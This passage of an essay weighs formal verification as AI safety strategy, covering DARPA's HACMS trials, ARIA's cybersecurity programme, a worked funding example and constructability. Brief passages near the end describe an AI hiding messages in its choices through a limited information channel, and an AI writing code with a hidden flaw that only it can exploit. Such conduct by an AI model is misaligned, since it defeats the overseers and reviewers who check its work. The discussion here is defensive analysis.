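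Partial protection helps even less against stronger attackers. If an attacker has ten routes and each works 90% of the time, closing nine still leaves a 90% chance of a break-in. A gatekeeper that requires a certificate for every order provides only this kind of partial protection if the maintenance login can send orders directly to the switches.

Engineers can improve these odds by placing a verified component where the routes meet. If all ten routes pass through one small filter, one proof about that filter replaces ten separate proofs, as long as nobody adds a route that bypasses it.

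### What HACMS verified and what it left alone

DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on a small open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. Kathleen Fisher led HACMS, and by November 2025 ARIA had chosen her as its next chief executive, so neither her account nor ARIA's enthusiasm for the programme is entirely impartial.

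Professional attackers, the Red Team, first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles with full access to the documents and source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter while it was flying, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, which came to about 80,000 lines. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a small language that rules out many common memory errors, and proved three properties:

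- The software never misuses memory in the ways that attackers commonly exploit.
- It drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

None of these properties guarantees that the quadcopter flies well, and an attacker could still jam the radio so that no message arrives. The new version also had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route by GPS. But the Red Team, again with all the source code, spent another six weeks trying to break in and could not.

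The next phase is better evidence of the value of an unfinished programme, because the researchers deliberately left part of the software unverified. They put Linux and a camera application on the same computer as the code that communicated with the ground, and used seL4 to keep the two apart. The Red Team received administrator access to the Linux side, which a real attacker would first have to gain. In six weeks, they could not break out of it or disturb the flight. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was in the air and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying. The safety pilot on Boeing's helicopter noticed no difference in how it handled.

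In the last phase, the helicopter received a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides any behaviour that would take it outside a set area. Malicious software, whether loaded by a maintenance worker or preinstalled on a camera, could not make the helicopter leave that area. The monitor is close to a gatekeeper whose world model contains little more than the aircraft's position. It still depends on accurate position readings.

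HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. A failed six-week attack is weaker evidence than a proof, and a Red Team with today's AI could try far more attacks in the same time. Still, the second phase shows that engineers can get useful protection without verifying everything, if a verified part separates the critical code from the rest.

Fisher and colleagues advise teams to write software and its proof together, since existing code is harder to verify. AI has weakened the case for this advice. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, an operating system that was not designed for verification. Operators of old equipment may therefore have more options than the HACMS researchers did.

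### Verified software in everyday use

Some of the most useful pieces are small. RockSalt, a checker that keeps untrusted code inside a browser's sandbox, has about 100 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof. According to Fisher and colleagues, it took less than two person-years to build and ran faster than Google's checker. Another team verified 407 lines of code that detect whether anyone has altered a message, and this code ran as fast as the version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

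Verified cryptography has spread furthest. Published standards define exactly what the code should do, and a browser maker can swap in a new routine without users noticing. Firefox has included verified code from the HACL* library since 2017, and Chrome uses arithmetic routines that a tool called Fiat Cryptography generates with proofs. But these routines are only a tiny part of a browser. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

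Larger verified systems have spread more slowly. In June 2025, eight years after HACMS ended, DARPA gathered more than 300 people to encourage wider use of formal methods. Daigle (2025), in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*, reports that the agency offered seed funding to defence companies willing to work with makers of formal methods tools. Fisher told the audience that the technology was "tried-and-true".

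If so, something other than the technology has held companies back. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. They also point out that verified software tends to reach the market later, and that software makers have rarely had to pay for the damage their mistakes cause. AI helps with the shortage of experts and the delay, but not with the lack of liability.

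The well-known results of 2026 are mostly demonstrations. Lean's developers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites this as a sign that AI can now verify real software. It is a good sign, but a program that never compressed anything would also satisfy that theorem. The verified version also won't protect anyone until the makers of phones, browsers and operating systems replace the old one with it.

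### ARIA's case for starting with cybersecurity

Ammann's argument begins with attackers, who can now use AI models to find mistakes that survived decades of expert review. One was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair mistakes, but they have to install each repair without interrupting important services. Each repair also fixes only one mistake, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them at once.

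In its call for proposals, ARIA argues that defenders have the natural advantage in "pure cyber", attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine. Data can reach a program in a limited number of ways, and engineers can in principle describe everything the program may do in response. If they prove that the program stays within that description, attackers have no vulnerability left to exploit. Engineers can't describe a power grid this completely, because they can't list everything that the weather and a million customers might do.

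The argument is sound for mistakes in code, but ARIA excludes deceived employees, badly configured systems, tampered supplies and secrets that leak through physical effects such as timing. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. ARIA puts the cost of cybercrime in 2020 at roughly £5 trillion, so that share would be £1.5 trillion to £2 trillion a year, and it values a robust solution at £1 trillion a year or more. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because criminals who can no longer break the software may send more fraudulent emails instead.

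ARIA wants targets where many routes meet, where one component protects many systems, and where somebody has a realistic plan to install it. It also prefers a series of targets in which the early ones are useful by themselves. One of its examples is SSH, the program with which administrators log in to servers from a distance:

1. The minimum is to verify the code that reads incoming data, sets up the encrypted connection and checks who is logging in.
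2. A more ambitious version adds the code that runs several sessions over one connection.
3. The final goal is a complete server that can replace the existing one.

A team that ran out of time after the first step would still have secured the part that anyone on the internet can reach.

A proof can also cover the wrong part of a system. WireGuard is software for private networks, and researchers have already proved important properties of its encryption. But separate software controls which devices may join such a network and what they may reach, and ARIA thinks most of the practical risk is there. If an employee leaves and the network keeps accepting her laptop, she can still reach systems she should no longer see, however good the encryption is.

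Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attack by the Red Team and one week for choosing the next target. If the programme ended suddenly, each team would probably have at least one finished component. Teams typically have two to four people, and ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026, so the first cycle should end in late October. No Red Team results are public yet. If a team has taken no steps to commercialise or deploy its work within a year of its project ending, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the work.

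The later cycles could also extend the proofs down from the source code to the machine code and eventually to the chip. Attackers will probably move to those layers as the upper ones become harder to break. But a proof about a processor needs an exact description of it, and manufacturers usually describe their chips in hundreds of pages of prose.

The choice between small components and a broad world model depends largely on whether the components and the tools used to build them will help later projects. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann hopes they will.

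### A worked example with an unknown window

Suppose a programme has a fixed yearly budget and two ways to spend it. The first is a broad project to build a world model with an enforced gatekeeper. It takes eight years of full funding and then has a 40% chance of working. Success would be worth 100 points, but the project is worth nothing if time runs out before it is finished. The second is to build verified components, which are worth 5 points for each of the first three years of funding and 2 points for each year after that, because the team secures the most important ones first.

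The window could last one, three or ten years, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. These probabilities roughly follow Lifland's forecast for the length of takeoff, and the other figures are invented. The table gives the value of four plans.

| Plan | 1-year window (30%) | 3-year window (30%) | 10-year window (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad project only | 0 | 0 | 40 | 16 |
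| Components only | 5 | 15 | 29 | 17.6 |
| Components for two years, then the broad project | 5 | 10 | 50 | 24.5 |
| Budget split evenly from the start | 2.5 | 7.5 | 19 | 10.6 |

Building the components first has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 29 = 17.6. This is the best option because the components are ready even if the window is short, and a ten-year window still leaves the eight years the broad project needs. The even split does worst because the broad project would need sixteen years at half funding and would never finish in time.

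That plan has no slack, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking.

| Change | Broad project only | Components only | Components, then the broad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 17.6 | 24.5 |
| The longest window lasts 9 years | 16 | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| The longest window lasts 9 years, and the broad project has a 50% chance of working | 20 | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| The broad project has a 10% chance of working | 4 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
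| The 10-year window has a 60% chance, and the others 20% each | 24 | 21.4 | 33 |
| Components are worth a fifth as much, because attackers go around them | 16 | 3.5 | 17.7 |

If the time available falls from ten years to nine, the best plan becomes the worst, because the team stops with seven-eighths of a world model. A planner who wants to do both projects therefore has to shorten the broad one. If the two years spent on components also cut the broad project from eight years to six, for example by producing reusable tools, the whole plan takes eight years and its value returns to 24.5 even with a nine-year window.

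The slow steps of the broad project, such as recording a winter of demand or negotiating a specification, are worth starting early because they cost little compared with a large engineering team. A programme could spend most of its money on components and still begin these steps in the first year. The even split in the example looks bad partly because the example assumes that money determines how long everything takes.

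An agreed slowdown favours the broad project because it makes a long window more likely. If the ten-year window has a 60% chance, building only the broad project is better than building only components. Better attackers also favour the broad project, because they reduce the value of partial protection. ARIA's choice of cybersecurity therefore looks best if the window is probably short and the verified components sit at points that attackers can't avoid.

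Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues for an "anytime" portfolio, a mixture of safety work that gives the best protection available at each stage. This leaves open how much of the money should go to work that is useful only once it is finished. In this example, the broad project belongs in the portfolio only if the team can plausibly finish it. A small chance of finishing doesn't justify giving the project a small share of the budget if that would slow the work down too much.

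### Objections to starting with small proofs

A narrow proof can make people feel safer than they are. An operator who buys a verified firewall might cancel the inspection that would have found the unprotected maintenance login. One supporter of guaranteed-safe AI compares the approach to a slice of Swiss cheese, which has holes and needs other slices behind it, and concedes that the word "guaranteed" suggests otherwise.

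ARIA tries to prevent this by rejecting proposals with vague or inflated claims and by judging teams on how clearly they state what their proofs leave out. It also requires them to publish their specifications and proofs. These rules help experts, but a grid operator is unlikely to read a specification in Lean. The operator needs a short list of attacks that the proof doesn't cover, and someone has to keep checking for new ways to bypass the component.

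Another objection is that this work also makes AI more capable. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies could train their models on the programme's tools. Better reasoning in code and mathematics would probably speed up AI research and shorten the window. In the example above, moving five percentage points of probability from the ten-year window to the one-year window lowers the best plan from 24.5 to 22.25.

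Ammann answered a version of this in her 2025 reply, writing that skill in formal methods resembles what AI could already do and that AI was clearly not in a fast takeoff at the time. The second part has become less convincing since METR's report on Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to accelerate first on easily checked tasks, and proving theorems is one. The better answer is that AI companies already train on proofs and have far more money than ARIA, so ARIA's tools can hardly move the window by anything like five points.

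The money could also go to other safety research. Under Ammann's reply, one reader welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Others answered that better security protects the models themselves, because a careful company's precautions no longer matter if a hostile state steals its powerful AI. Ammann adds that verified infrastructure limits the damage a rogue AI or its user can do.

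Both answers are reasonable, but they justify only some kinds of verified software. A bank has good reason to pay for a secure payment system, so public money would add little there. It would do more for widely used components that nobody owns and for specifications that several industries could reuse. Verified software also competes with other safety work for scarce specialists. Someone who can verify a kernel could instead work on the theory needed for a broad world model, although AI now lets one specialist do much more of the routine proof work.

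### Designs that give up full proof

If a full proof takes too long, a team can still get part of its value. The option that takes the least work is to have a tool check a weak property throughout the code. Facebook's Infer checks each change to the company's code in less than ten minutes and rules out only a few kinds of mistake, such as using a memory address that points to nothing. It provides almost no evidence that the software does its job, but it covers millions of lines.

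HACMS's geofence is a stronger option. A grid operator could verify only the battery check described earlier, which protects the energy needed to restart the grid, and leave most of the world model for later. The check would not prevent every blackout, but it could be working long before a complete gatekeeper was ready.

A team can also relax Ammann's rule that only one answer may be correct. The rule stops an AI from hiding messages in its choices, and she suggests limiting how much information each choice can carry instead. But at 4 bits per hourly decision, an AI could still send about 35,000 bits in a year, or roughly 700 words of text, so a limit that seems small for one decision may be too high for a system in constant use.

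In 2024, Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed constructability, in which developers would use AI to write other AI systems as ordinary, readable code instead of training large neural networks. People could then inspect, test and replace each part. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also ends in readable code, but it requires a proof that the code meets a specification. Constructability doesn't rely mainly on proof, so a part can go into use after careful review, and a proof can follow if time allows.

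For a power grid, one module might forecast demand, another might choose which stations to run, and a third might check each line against its limits. An engineer reading the third could notice that it has no rule for transformers that overheat, an omission nobody could find by reading the weights of a neural network. Each module would also be useful alone, even if the others were never finished.

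The main uncertainty is whether readable code can match neural networks at tasks such as recognising images or understanding language, where decades of handwritten rules did much worse. Grid control is more promising because engineers already know many of the rules.

Reading the code also takes about 25 person-years for a million lines at the audit rate assumed earlier. Even if the code is readable, a capable AI could write a module that looks harmless but contains a flaw that only it knows how to use. A proof would catch that flaw if the specification covered it, but a reviewer would have to notice it. Constructability is therefore safest where the AI that writes the code is not much better at hiding flaws than people are at finding them.
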